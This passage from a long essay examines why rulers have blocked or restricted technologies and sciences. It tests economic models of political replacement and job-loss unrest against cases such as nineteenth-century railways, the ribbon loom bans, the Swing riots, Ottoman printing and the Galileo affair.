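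| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if she allows it | That chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival if she blocks it | Her choice in peacetime | Her choice with a strong enemy (φδ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Block | Allow |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 | Block | Block |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Allow | Allow |

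The enemy narrows the blocking range to between about 0.26 and 0.33. Even a stronger enemy wouldn't eliminate the range, because from this point on it lowers both chances of escape by the same proportion. This qualifies the popular argument, close to Vinge's, that competition between countries makes every ban impossible. In the model, competition changes the minds of rulers who were nearly undecided, but a ruler who is safe only as long as nothing changes may still prefer to accept the risk from the neighbour.

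The result fits Japan well. The country had gone two centuries without a foreign enemy, and it began to industrialise soon after American warships appeared in 1853. Its new leaders kept control during industrialisation by breaking the power of the regional lords, leaving much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, and copying a Prussian constitution that kept most power at the top.

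### Rents and schooling

So far the queen's only income has been tax. Acemoglu and Robinson add *rents*, income that a ruler gets from holding power and that doesn't grow with new technology, such as the proceeds of royal estates worked by serfs. The more rent she collects, the more she loses if she falls from power, and the less the explosive adds to her total income.

Rents can lead a queen to block an explosive she would otherwise allow. At μ = 0.15 and without rents, she allows it, because allowing it is worth 0.715 to her and blocking it 0.70. If she has royal estates and values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, she blocks the explosive once the estates bring in more than about 35 per cent of what she collects in tax.

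Education, by contrast, makes a ruler less likely to block the explosive. Skilled workers get more out of new technology, which raises the tax she can collect from it without changing the rents. But Acemoglu and Robinson add that educated people may find it easier to organise against her, so she may have the same reason to refuse schools as to refuse the explosive. This is where their model comes closest to the suppression of knowledge itself. Elsewhere it covers only restrictions on using an invention.

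Blocking can also end on its own. Every new ruler allows one innovation on taking power, so technology improves a little each time a ruler falls. Eventually the taxes from the modern economy may outgrow the rents, after which no ruler has a reason to block. That could take a very long time, and it never happens if the innovation is so dangerous that a ruler would block it even without rents.

### Railways in Austria and Russia

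Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to nineteenth-century industry, using Austria and Russia as their main examples of rulers blocking innovation. Of the new technologies, rulers in both countries seem to have feared railways most openly, because trains could carry revolutionaries as well as goods.

Emperor Francis I of Austria refused plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The historian Herman Freudenberger, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, traced this attitude to the 1790s. High officials, alarmed by the French Revolution, thought factories would create a class of workers who would spread its ideas, and preferred a population of farmers. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, Austria had to wait for its first railway until Francis died in 1835. The government kept his policies until the revolution of 1848, then freed the peasants and began to promote industry.

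The fear is well documented, but Austria was not as closed to railways before 1848 as this suggests. A horse-drawn line carrying salt from the Alps to Bohemia opened in stages from 1827, while Francis was still emperor. The banker Salomon Rothschild financed Austria's first steam railway, which opened outside Vienna in 1837, reached Brno in 1839, and was named after the new emperor, Ferdinand.

In Russia, Count Kankrin, the finance minister of Tsar Nicholas I, rejected railway proposals because trains would encourage "frequent and useless travel" and add to the restlessness of the age. Nicholas's government feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities, that railways would let them travel, and that education would turn people against the monarchy. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, started a large railway programme, freed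 the serfs and reformed the courts.

Russia built more than one railway line while Nicholas reigned, from 1825 to 1855, contrary to what Acemoglu and Robinson say. A 27-kilometre line from St Petersburg to the palaces south of the city opened in 1837. In 1842 Nicholas ordered a line of about 650 kilometres from St Petersburg to Moscow, which opened in 1851. That year he also authorised surveys for a line to Warsaw. He built slowly and may well have shared his minister's worries, but he chose to build a few lines that were useful to the state, which is much closer to reserving a technology than to banning it.

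The Crimean War still looks like the best evidence for the foreign-threat result, because Russian policy changed quickly after a defeat that exposed the country's backwardness. But as Acemoglu and Robinson note, the defeat probably also made the tsar less secure at home, and in their model this could have had the same effect even without a foreign threat. If μ falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the queen in the example switches from blocking to allowing. We therefore can't separate the two explanations using the Russian case.

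The tsars' fear proved reasonable. Industry brought the strikes of 1902 and 1903, and the new industrial workers helped make the revolution of 1905. Rulers who fear losing power because of an invention are sometimes right, and a government that reads this history may become more inclined to block new technology.

### Britain and Prussia

Britain's landowners controlled politics before 1850 and did little to bring about the industrial revolution, but they didn't resist it. Acemoglu and Robinson think the landowners felt safe because the House of Lords protected their interests, they gave up power in small steps over a century, and many of them had money in trade and so had less to lose. In the early seventeenth century, by contrast, officials had been hostile or at best indifferent to industry because they feared unemployment and unrest.

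Acemoglu and Robinson raise an obvious objection to their own argument in a footnote. The landowners did eventually lose their power, so those who looked far enough ahead should have blocked the factories. The best answer seems to be that the loss was slow enough for each generation to live with, and that rulers in the model have to worry only about being replaced in the near future. Or the landowners may not have foreseen the loss.

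The Junkers, the great landowners of eastern Prussia, opposed factories in their region because they expected factories to spread socialism. The Prussian state was suspicious of railways at first and was mainly interested in industry with military uses. Then the revolutions of 1848 frightened landowners and industrialists into an alliance. The Junkers later got tariffs that protected their grain. The constitution of the new German Empire also gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the upper chamber, enough for its conservative elite to block most national laws it disliked. The Junkers could now let industry grow without expecting it to remove them from power.

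In Britain and Prussia, the people in charge stopped objecting to the technology once they had protected their own position. Acemoglu and Robinson think that a threat to a group's power matters more than lost income, since a group that keeps its power can usually tax those who gain from the technology. Instead of blocking an invention he fears, a ruler can therefore change the political arrangements so that it no longer threatens him.

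### The Woosung railway

In the most famous case of a government destroying a railway, Qing dynasty officials in China removed a working line near Shanghai. The usual account is that they bought it in order to tear it up, out of superstition, but their reasons were more complicated.

The British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. built a light railway about nine miles long from Shanghai to Woosung without the Chinese government's permission. Shen Baozhen, the region's governor-general, at first believed that the company was building a road. The trains began running in the summer of 1876, and in October British diplomats and Chinese officials agreed that China would buy the line and take it over a year later. Riding it became a popular and fashionable outing. The line seems to have earned money, and by the company's account about half its shareholders were Chinese. The officials took possession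 in October 1877 and soon removed the rails.

Historians have come to take the official objections more seriously. *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877* (Pong, 1973) lists the usual ones: railways would help foreign armies move inland, disturb *feng-shui* (the spiritual forces in the landscape), offend officials and peasants, and take away people's livelihoods. The fear of foreign expansion had a basis, since the British consul privately reported that the company meant to extend the line when it could. The missing permit was partly a pretext, since an official of the Chinese foreign office told a British diplomat that the government would have refused a proper application too.

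Shen didn't object to railways that Chinese people controlled. He had opened coal mines in Taiwan with a mechanised tramway, and he approved a plan to lay the Woosung rails there, but no money came and the rails rusted. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) calls him a reformer and blames the line's final loss on the government's inability to raise funds for large projects. *China's First Railroads*, part of the digital history project Bodies and Structures 2.0, puts more weight on worries about the railway's political and economic effects and on the lack of the throne's consent. The two explanations are compatible, since fear and wounded authority can explain why the line was removed from Shanghai, while lack of money explains why it never ran again.

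The court in Beijing was more hostile to railways than Shen was. According to *Eisenbahn/Kultur* (2004), a volume edited by Günter Dinhobl, the court resisted building them until the 1890s, while reformers in the provinces understood how important they were. A coal tramway opened in the north in 1881, and the Woosung line reopened in 1898. China went without the Woosung railway for about two decades, although nobody had stopped Chinese engineers from learning how railways work.

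In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign threat makes a ruler more willing to accept an innovation. The Woosung case exposes a gap in this result, because the foreigners who frightened Chinese officials also owned the railway, and accepting it would have strengthened them. A government under foreign threat has good reason to want a technology, but much less reason to accept it if the foreigners it fears would control it.

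### The people who vouch for the ruler

A ruler may have a reason to block a technology even if he isn't worried about a rival. In Coşgel and colleagues' model of the Ottoman delay in printing, collecting taxes by force is expensive. It costs less if people believe the ruler has a right to the taxes, so he pays others to persuade them. In the Ottoman Empire, religious scholars did much of this persuading, for instance by naming the sultan in the Friday sermon. Their influence came largely from teaching in person, and cheap books would have weakened it.

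In the model, θ (theta) measures how fully people use the new technology, from 1 (no use) to θ* (the most productive use). Output rises in proportion to θ. The share of output that reaches the ruler is proportional to e^(λθ), where λ (lambda) is positive if the technology strengthens the people who vouch for him and negative if it weakens them. His revenue is therefore proportional to θ · e^(λθ). When λ is negative, revenue rises at first because there is more to tax, peaks at θ = −1/λ, and then falls because people are less willing to pay.

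Three policies follow. Suppose full use would double output, so θ* is 2:

- With λ at −0.25, the technology does little harm to the ruler's standing. Full use raises his revenue by 56 per cent, and he allows it freely.
- With λ at −0.8, he does best by restricting use to θ = 1.25. That raises his revenue by only about 2 per cent, but full use would cut it by 10 per cent.
- With λ at −1.2, any use at all lowers his revenue, and he bans the technology.

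Enforcement also costs money, which makes restrictions less likely. Coşgel and colleagues think the Ottomans kept this cost down by restricting a typeface, which officials could recognise at a glance, instead of judging books one by one.

This account's strength is that it explains why Ottoman rulers treated firearms and printing so differently. The Ottomans learned of firearms in the 1380s, and by the middle of the sixteenth century most of the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them. Guns helped them conquer new territory to tax and made soldiers better at collecting taxes, so λ was positive. A general Ottoman dislike of novelty can't explain the difference. In western Europe, the Church already mattered much less to kings, and universities had broken its hold on book production, so rulers had less to fear from printing, and more than 110 presses were working there by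 1480.

The model may also explain the Ottoman printing licence of 1727. By then a few families controlled the top religious posts, and the scholars had lost standing with ordinary people. Local notables were collecting taxes and vouching for the sultan instead. Their influence came from land, family and public works, so printing no longer threatened the people he depended on most.

The model's weakness is that it is meant to explain a general ban on Ottoman printing that may never have existed. Coşgel and colleagues argue that there was surely enough demand for a printing industry to succeed had it not been severely restricted, but the unsold copies of Avicenna suggest otherwise. The middle policy, in which the ruler allows some uses and forbids others, fits the better-documented facts. The licence of 1727, which left out religious books, is roughly what a sultan would grant if he wanted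 the benefits of printing without weakening his scholars.

### Models without measurements

Acemoglu and Robinson interpret a handful of countries and run no statistical test of their model. They are fairly open about this, and end their revised paper by calling for numerical measures of political competition and of rulers' attitudes to technology, and for a study of how the two are related. They cite statistical work on former colonies in support, but it tests whether countries with good institutions gained more from industrialisation, not whether moderately secure rulers block more than very weak or very strong ones. About a decade later, Coşgel and colleagues also built a model and applied it to cases.

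The missing measurements matter because the model predicts that rulers are most likely to block innovation when they are moderately secure. Acemoglu and Robinson say that Russia opened up after its tsar became less secure, and that Prussia opened up after its landowners became more secure. Both fit the model, but so would almost any reform that followed a political upheaval. The Ottoman and Chinese cases have the same problem, because their emperors look very secure and so should have welcomed innovation. The first 2002 version answers that they weren't secure, since Ottoman sultans were often deposed or killed and the Qing were foreign conquerors. The revision keeps this answer and adds that γ may have been very high. Either explanation could be true, but each seems to have been chosen after the outcome was known.

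The best Ottoman example doesn't quite match the model, because the ruler favoured the innovation and powerful subjects blocked it. Sultan Selim III wanted to modernise his army and tax system in the 1790s, partly because he feared Russia. In 1807, soldiers, judges and landholders who expected to lose by the reforms combined to depose him, and their success would have made the next sultan more careful.

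Growth figures raise another doubt. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Between 1860 and 1913, Germany rose from 15 to 85, Austria-Hungary from 11 to 32 and Russia from 8 to 20. Most of the gap therefore opened after the Austrian and Russian governments had, by Acemoglu and Robinson's own account, stopped blocking industry. Growth in both empires did speed up after 1860, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect, but something other than rulers' fear of losing power must explain much of Germany's lead.

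The model also gives the ruler only two choices, to allow an innovation or to block it, so the queen can't move the chemist into the royal arsenal. Real governments often tried to control an innovation instead: Nicholas built the railways he wanted, Japan's leaders handed industry to families they could supervise, and Shen tried to take the Woosung rails to Taiwan. Adding this choice would probably make outright blocking rarer, since a ruler who controls an invention gets much of the gain with less of the danger.

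A proper test would need to score how secure governments were in power without first looking at what they did about technology. This seems feasible for railways. A researcher could rate several dozen states in 1830 by how often their rulers had fallen to coups, revolts or elections, then compare the ratings with the dates on which each state approved its first steam line. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, states in the middle of the ranking should have delayed longest.

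## Fear of unrest among displaced workers

A machine can worry a ruler even if it makes no rival stronger, because it can put many people out of work at once. If the queen's quarrymen lose their jobs to the new explosive, she may have to feed them as well as face riots. She can keep the explosive out of the mines or send soldiers to protect the mine owners. Rulers have done both, though the two most quoted examples of a ruler siding with the workers were not bans.

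### Vespasian's columns and Elizabeth's stockings

An engineer offered Vespasian, the Roman emperor from 69 to 79 CE, a cheap way to move some heavy columns to the Capitol. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Vespasian*, written about forty years after the emperor's death, Vespasian rewarded the man well but refused to use the invention, saying "You must let me feed my poor commons."

The remark makes sense only if free people earned wages by hauling stone. The historian Lionel Casson thought that slave gangs built Rome and read the passage differently, but Brunt (1980), in *Free Labour and Public Works at Rome*, called his reading impossible. Gerding (2019), in *Public building and clientage*, reports that Brunt's view has won more support, and compares building jobs to the emperors' handouts of grain and cash. Almost 80 per cent of the cost of the Baths of Caracalla went on the workforce.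 Brunt also reports that his colleague G. E. M. de Ste Croix thought the anecdote fictional, because Vespasian could have used such a device to build fortifications. But even if the story is true, the emperor only turned down a cheaper way of doing his own building work, and nothing in it suggests that he stopped the engineer from selling the device to someone else.

According to an English story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman, a patent for the knitting frame he invented in 1589 because it would ruin the poor who lived by knitting. The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2019 quoted the words attributed to her. The economist Timothy Taylor traced them in Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) to a history of the trade that Gravenor Henson published in 1831. Henson was a trade union leader who wanted the government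 to regulate industry so that workers could live decently, and the story of a queen protecting knitters supported his argument. He heard it from old stocking makers, one of whom had begun his apprenticeship in 1711, more than a century after Elizabeth died.

Even in Henson's account, Elizabeth refuses Lee money and a monopoly but doesn't forbid the frame. She says she might have granted him a monopoly on silk stockings, which would have affected few of her subjects. Monopolies were unpopular by then, since courtiers held patents on more than a hundred goods, including salt and iron.

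Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) lists the surviving documents, and the earliest to mention Lee is a partnership agreement of June 1600. In 1609 the London Weavers' Company admitted him and set a fee of £1 for each machine he installed, which is hard to reconcile with a ban. Henson says Lee died of a broken heart in Paris in 1610, but he was in business in Rouen by 1612 and still alive in March 1615. According to a petition from the trade in 1657, seven of his workmen brought their frames back to England. By 1714 the country had 8,000 or 9,000 frames.

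### The act against gig mills

Parliament banned gig mills in the early 1550s, under Edward VI. These machines raised the nap on woollen cloth with rollers covered in teasels (prickly seed heads), replacing men who did this by hand. But Parliament's stated reason was that the mills damaged cloth. English clothiers depended on foreign buyers who often complained about quality, and in 1640 royal commissioners were still blaming gig mills for spoiling cloth. Some members may also have been thinking of jobs, but the act is weak evidence of that.

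The ban on gig mills was also weakly enforced. Victoria County History's *Textile industries since 1550* (1959), a study of Wiltshire, found that the mills never wholly disappeared and that clothiers in Wiltshire and Gloucestershire used them on coarse cloth for export early in the eighteenth century.

Fear of unemployment could also work in favour of large employers. In 1555 Parliament limited the number of looms that cloth masters in the countryside could keep. When an informer took several masters to court in the 1570s, the government saw that enforcing the limit would put many people out of work, and in 1576 Parliament exempted Wiltshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset. Once enough people earn their living from a new way of working, banning it also risks unrest.

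### The ribbon loom

The clearest examples of bans meant to protect jobs are those on the ribbon loom. A weaver at an ordinary loom made one ribbon at a time, while the new loom could make sixteen or twenty. A boy who knew nothing about weaving could work some versions of it.

The most dramatic story comes from a book published in Venice in 1636. Its author had heard from a man in Danzig (now Gdańsk) that around 1580 the city council, fearing that the loom would make beggars of many workers, suppressed it and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. This is hearsay from about half a century later, and it closely resembles the tale of Tiberius and the glassmaker. The evidence for later bans is much better and includes the texts of several decrees.

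| Place | Year | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden | About 1621 | Prohibited the loom after weavers rioted |
| Dutch Republic | 1623 | Restricted its use, renewed the restrictions in 1639 and 1648, and relaxed them somewhat in 1661 |
| Spanish Netherlands | 1664 | Banned it, while complaining that people were smuggling in ribbons made on such looms |
| Frankfurt | 1666 | Refused an application to set one up |
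| Cologne | 1676 | Banned it |
| Holy Roman Empire | 1685 | Banned it by imperial decree and renewed the ban in 1719 |
| Saxony | 1720 | Banned it, then lifted the ban in 1765 |

The imperial ban came from lobbying by the German lace-weavers and the councils of Augsburg and Cologne. They asked the influential Count of Hanau to seek a general prohibition, and he took their case to the empire's princes.

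Governments kept renewing the bans, which suggests that weavers kept ignoring them. Other places profited by not having a ban. Around 1670 Basel's weavers copied a Dutch loom, which according to the Historisches Museum Basel finally gave them an edge over their French competitors. A Prussian king paid for a ribbon loom near Berlin in 1718 or 1728. When Saxony lifted its ban, the government explained that other German states had already dropped theirs. It then offered 50 thalers for every loom that could weave twelve to fifteen silk ribbons at once.

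### Britain sides with the machines

In 1726, Wiltshire weavers rioted over pay. The government pardoned the one man arrested in the county, and the Privy Council brought weavers and employers together to reach an agreement, which Parliament made law. In 1738, a crowd around Trowbridge cut the threads in the looms during another pay dispute, and the authorities hanged three of the leaders.

Parliament then began to protect machines specifically. An act of 1769 made it a capital crime for rioters to demolish a mill, and one of 1788 set a penalty of up to fourteen years' transportation for breaking stocking frames. In 1809, after two inquiries, Parliament repealed the old laws on woollen manufacture, which cloth workers had been trying to get the courts to enforce against new machinery.

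The Luddites, named after an imaginary leader called Ludd, began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. In March 1812 Parliament made frame breaking a capital crime, although the poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. The Nottinghamshire frames had developed from the one Lee invented more than two hundred years earlier, and the knitters objected mainly to low pay and shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire the Luddites attacked newer cloth-finishing machines that threatened their jobs. The authorities in York hanged seventeen men in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner and the others for crimes such as attacking a mill or stealing weapons.

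Local officials were less eager than Parliament to defend machinery. In Wiltshire, much of the county sympathised with the workers who fought the return of the gig mill in 1802, and magistrates were reluctant to help the clothiers. The workers also had a good legal argument, since Edward VI's act against gig mills was still in force. But according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history of the period, it wasn't clear that the new machine was the one Parliament had banned.

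### Frey's explanation

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the industrial revolution often blocked labour-saving machines because they had little to gain from them and feared that angry workers would rebel. He argues that Britain's rulers came to support such machines mainly because merchants and manufacturers who profited from them had gained political influence, and because competition between states had made falling behind foreign rivals more dangerous than unrest at home.

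The history of the ribbon loom supports the second reason. The Saxon government cited its neighbours' policies as a reason for lifting its ban, and the authorities in the Spanish Netherlands could see smuggled ribbons undercutting their own weavers. Competition within countries also encouraged adoption, as when Wiltshire clothiers took up the gig mill in about 1800 after losing trade to Gloucestershire.

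Merchant influence explains less. The Dutch Republic was probably the most merchant-dominated state in Europe in 1623, yet it restricted the ribbon loom. Hamburg, a trading city run largely by merchants, reportedly burned a ribbon loom in public. Merchants who employed hundreds of hand weavers may have wanted such restrictions too, so it matters which merchants had influence and whether they owned the machines.

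The English half of Frey's contrast is also weaker than it looks, because neither Elizabeth's refusal nor the gig-mill act is good evidence that the government banned machines to prevent unrest. The change was sharper on the Continent, where governments banned a machine to save jobs and later paid people to install it.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Rulers had reason to fear unrest. In 1830, English farm workers burned barns and smashed threshing machines, often after sending threatening letters signed by a fictional "Captain Swing". In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how much the machines contributed to the unrest.

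Threshing, or beating grain loose from the husks, provided up to half of a farm worker's winter income before mechanisation. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. Caprettini and Voth located these machines by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements and adding the machines listed in official farming surveys. They matched the locations with records of more than 3,000 riots and attacks in 1830–32, across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

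This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil, which they took to affect riots only through the machines. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer riots. They estimated that each extra machine caused about 6.5 more riots, while the ordinary comparison gives less than 0.4.

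The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is probably much too high if taken literally. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them, so the advertisements missed most machines. If they caught about one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. Soil might also have affected rioting other than through the machines, for example if the poor harvest of 1830 hit wheat-growing parishes hardest. Caprettini and Voth answer that heavy-soil parishes were no calmer than others before 1830, but there was so little rioting then that a difference would have been hard to detect.

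They also found that the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where workers could look for other jobs. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had kept animals. They regard both results as only suggestive.

The government sent troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19. In Norfolk some magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, told magistrates in December 1830 not to give such advice, because the machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property.

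### Economic losers and political losers

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that people who lose income from a technology rarely stop it. Those without political power can't block it, and those who expect to keep their power gain more by taxing it than by blocking it. Rulers who fear losing power therefore have both the means and a reason to block it, as in the political replacement effect.

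Their model can be put in terms of the explosive. Suppose a guild of quarrymen governs the kingdom, and a rival firm wants to use the explosive. The guild earns a profit Π from its old methods and collects taxes T from the public while it rules. If it lets the rival in, it loses Π but can collect R by taxing the rival. Blocking costs C. The guild keeps power with probability q if it blocks and s if it doesn't, and s is never higher than q. It blocks when

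(q − s)T + Π − sR > C

Suppose Π is 10, T is 20, R is 12 and C is 1. A guild that is certain to stay in power either way gets 29 from blocking the explosive and 32 from allowing it, so it allows it. If allowing the explosive would cut the guild's chance of keeping power from 90 to 70 per cent, the guild gets 27 from blocking and 22.4 from allowing, so it blocks.

This result holds only if the explosive is a big improvement. If the guild could collect only 8 from the rival, it would get 29 by blocking the explosive and 28 by allowing it, so it would block it even if its power were completely safe. Rulers who would lose economically may therefore still block a modest improvement, as Acemoglu and Robinson's condition implies.

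Taxation is also harder in practice. The council of a weaving town could tax a ribbon-maker who set up there, but not one in Basel, and it would then have had to distribute the money to hundreds of displaced weavers. Something like this did happen in Wiltshire in 1793, when landlords and parish officers, alarmed by the rising cost of poor relief, offered clothiers a subsidy to keep sending spinning out to the villages. The landlords were losing money but not power, and they tried to subsidize hand work instead of banning the machines, much as the theory predicts.

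The theory's claim that losers without political power "cannot impede technological progress" fits the evidence less well. Yorkshire weavers adopted the fly-shuttle, which speeds up weaving, soon after 1760. When someone tried to introduce it in Trowbridge, Wiltshire, in 1792, the authorities had to call in dragoons, and in 1803 most Wiltshire weavers had still never seen one. Crowds attacked looms fitted with it as late as 1822. Violence had delayed the machine for decades in one county, even though the law was against the rioters. An early version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that farmers in the areas of the 1830 riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards. Caprettini and Voth left this finding out of the published article, so it deserves less weight.

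A defender of Acemoglu and Robinson could fairly reply that Wiltshire only lost business to other places, and that England as a whole mechanised. The ribbon loom is harder for their theory to explain, because the bans covered much of central Europe and lasted, at least on paper, for generations. Councils might count as potential political losers if they feared that rioting weavers would overthrow them. But if any riot counts as a threat to power, the theory can explain every ban and no longer predicts much. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call their explanation of why some landed elites blocked industry and others didn't "speculative".

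### How much unrest it takes

There seems to be no fixed level of unrest at which rulers ban a machine. Leiden's magistrates gave in to riots in a single town, and the German princes acted on petitions. But the English government never banned the threshing machine, even though the country had the largest wave of unrest in its history in 1830.

Who has to deal with the workers' anger seems to matter more. Town councillors lived among the weavers, often shared power with their guilds and had few soldiers, whereas Parliament was further away, represented mostly property owners and had an army. This would also explain why magistrates in Wiltshire and Norfolk were softer on machine breakers than ministers in London. Workers' ability to organise also mattered. The spinning machines of the 1780s took work from village women scattered across Wiltshire, and there was little rioting until 1791, when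 employers adapted the carding machine, which combs wool, to do men's work.

The machine's economic value probably mattered too. Ribbons were a small luxury trade, so a prince could give up the extra output with little loss, while cloth and grain were among the main products of the British economy.

All of these governments restricted the use of machines, but apart from the doubtful Danzig story, none of them tried to wipe out the knowledge of how to build one. Makers of ribbon looms kept their designs secret, but only from competitors. Britain came closest to suppressing the know-how itself, but Parliament's aim was to stop foreigners from using the machines that British soldiers were protecting at home. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and merchants from exporting many kinds of textile machinery until 1843.

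## Fear for official doctrine

Rulers have banned sciences that contradicted the teaching that justified their rule, even when those sciences, like the theory that the earth moves, put nobody out of work and gave no rebel a weapon. In Coşgel and colleagues' model, cheap books threatened the Ottoman scholars who vouched for the sultan because people would need those scholars less. A science can do more damage by showing that the people who vouch for the ruler are wrong. In the queen's kingdom, the priests teach that only the gods can make thunder, and each explosion the chemist sets off contradicts this.

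### Almanzor and the library of Córdoba

Al-Hakam II, caliph of Córdoba from 961 to 976, collected books from across the Islamic world. Later writers credit him with 400,000 volumes, a figure that is probably too high. His heir was a boy of about ten, and an ambitious official, Ibn Abi Amir, soon took over the government in the boy's name. Spanish histories call him Almanzor, from a title he adopted later.

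The main account of what Almanzor did to the library comes from Said al-Andalusi, a judge in Toledo writing in 1068, about ninety years afterwards. Almanzor entered with religious scholars and told them to pick out the books on the "ancient sciences", meaning logic, astronomy and other subjects that the Arabs had adopted from the Greeks. He spared medicine and arithmetic, along with books on language, poetry, history and Islamic law. His men burned some of the condemned books and threw others into the palace wells and covered them with earth and stones.

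In Said's account, nobody petitioned for the burning. Almanzor wanted to please ordinary people, many of whom suspected anyone who studied these subjects of heresy, and to make the dead caliph look bad. He had no hereditary claim to rule and needed the support of the religious scholars. He therefore mainly feared losing power, and defended doctrine to keep it.

Said loved the ancient sciences and had reason to make Almanzor look bad, but he also recorded that some books on the forbidden subjects survived. He wrote that they were among the volumes sold cheaply when the palace library was broken up during the civil war that began in 1009. Until then, scholars had kept quiet about their interest in these subjects, though the astronomer Maslama of Madrid worked in Córdoba throughout Almanzor's rule. The ban ended when the government that had imposed it fell. The local kings who divided up the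 caliphate competed for scholars, and Said's city, Toledo, became a centre of astronomy.

### The Church and the moving earth

The Catholic Church tolerated the idea of a moving earth for about seventy years before banning it. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) reports that Pope Clement VII heard of Copernicus's theory in 1533 and liked it. Copernicus published it in 1543.

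The Protestant Reformation made the Church much more anxious about who could interpret the Bible. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index*, a list of forbidden books. It condemned about 1,000 writings, and more than half of them contained nothing against religion, as Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert explain in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021). The Church listed them because their authors had left the Catholic faith.

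Two Dominican friars in Florence started the Church's case against the idea that the earth moves. Tommaso Caccini preached against Galileo and his followers in December 1614. A few weeks later, Niccolò Lorini sent the Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, a copy of a letter in which Galileo argued that the Bible was not meant to teach astronomy. In February 1616 the Inquisition's advisers declared that the idea of a motionless sun at the centre of the world was foolish in philosophy and formally heretical.

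The decree of 5 March 1616 suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected, but completely banned a booklet by Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a friar who had tried to show that the Bible could be read to fit the theory. The harsher treatment of Foscarini suggests that the Church worried less about the astronomy than about people reinterpreting Scripture without permission. In 1620 it published about ten corrections to Copernicus's book, most of which presented the earth's motion as a device for calculation. Astronomers could go on using his methods. The historian Owen Gingerich, who tracked down nearly all the surviving copies, found the corrections in more than half of the copies that had been in Italy and in very few elsewhere.

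Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 had passed the Church's censors, but it plainly favoured Copernicus, and it gave one of Pope Urban VIII's favourite arguments to a character called Simplicio, who loses most of the debates. In 1633 the Inquisition found Galileo "vehemently suspected of heresy", made him renounce the theory, banned the book and kept him under house arrest until he died in 1642. A writer for the Vatican Observatory thinks the affair had much to do with the personality of Urban, who once had birds killed because their noise irritated him. Politics probably mattered too, since a Spanish cardinal had publicly accused Urban in 1632 of failing to defend the Catholic cause against Protestants. But these explanations apply only to the trial, because the decree of 1616 was issued under an earlier pope.

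The Church lifted the ban slowly. It dropped its general prohibition of books on the moving earth from the Index of 1758, allowed Catholics in Rome to print such books in 1822, and left Copernicus and Galileo off the Index of 1835. By then astronomers had long accepted that the earth moves.

Embarrassment over Galileo later made the Church more careful. In the 1870s Raffaello Caverni, an Italian priest, published a book sympathetic to evolution. *Raffaello Caverni and the Society for the progress of the sciences* (2012) describes how the Vatican avoided an official ruling on evolution because it feared another Galileo case. The Vatican put Caverni's book on the Index without publicly giving its reasons, and it never listed Darwin's.

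### "Jewish physics" in Nazi Germany

Two German Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led the campaign against "Jewish physics". They were experimenters who disliked the abstract mathematics of relativity and quantum mechanics. They called these theories Jewish, largely because of Einstein, and promoted a "German physics" in their place.

The Nazi government gave them part of what they wanted. A law of April 1933 removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities, and drove many of the best physicists abroad. But the law applied whatever subject a professor taught, and the government never outlawed relativity.

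In July 1937 the weekly paper of the SS, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, attacked the physicist Werner Heisenberg as a "white Jew", its term for a non-Jew it accused of thinking like a Jew. Heisenberg wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and his mother passed the letter on through Himmler's mother, whom she knew. Himmler had Heisenberg investigated for a year. Ludwig Prandtl, whose work on airflow mattered to the air force, told Himmler that the country needed theoretical physics. In July 1938 Himmler cleared Heisenberg, but advised him to separate scientific results from the politics of the people who found them when he lectured.

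Lenard and Stark's supporters still kept Heisenberg out of a professorship in Munich, which went in 1939 to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer with no standing in theoretical physics. Their influence then declined. At a meeting in Munich in November 1940, physicists from both camps agreed that relativity and quantum mechanics were established parts of physics. In January 1942 the head of the German Physical Society, Carl Ramsauer, warned the education ministry that attacks on theoretical physics were causing Germany to fall behind the Americans and the British. Officials became more willing to support the subject, but the physicists who had emigrated did not come back.

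### Soviet genetics

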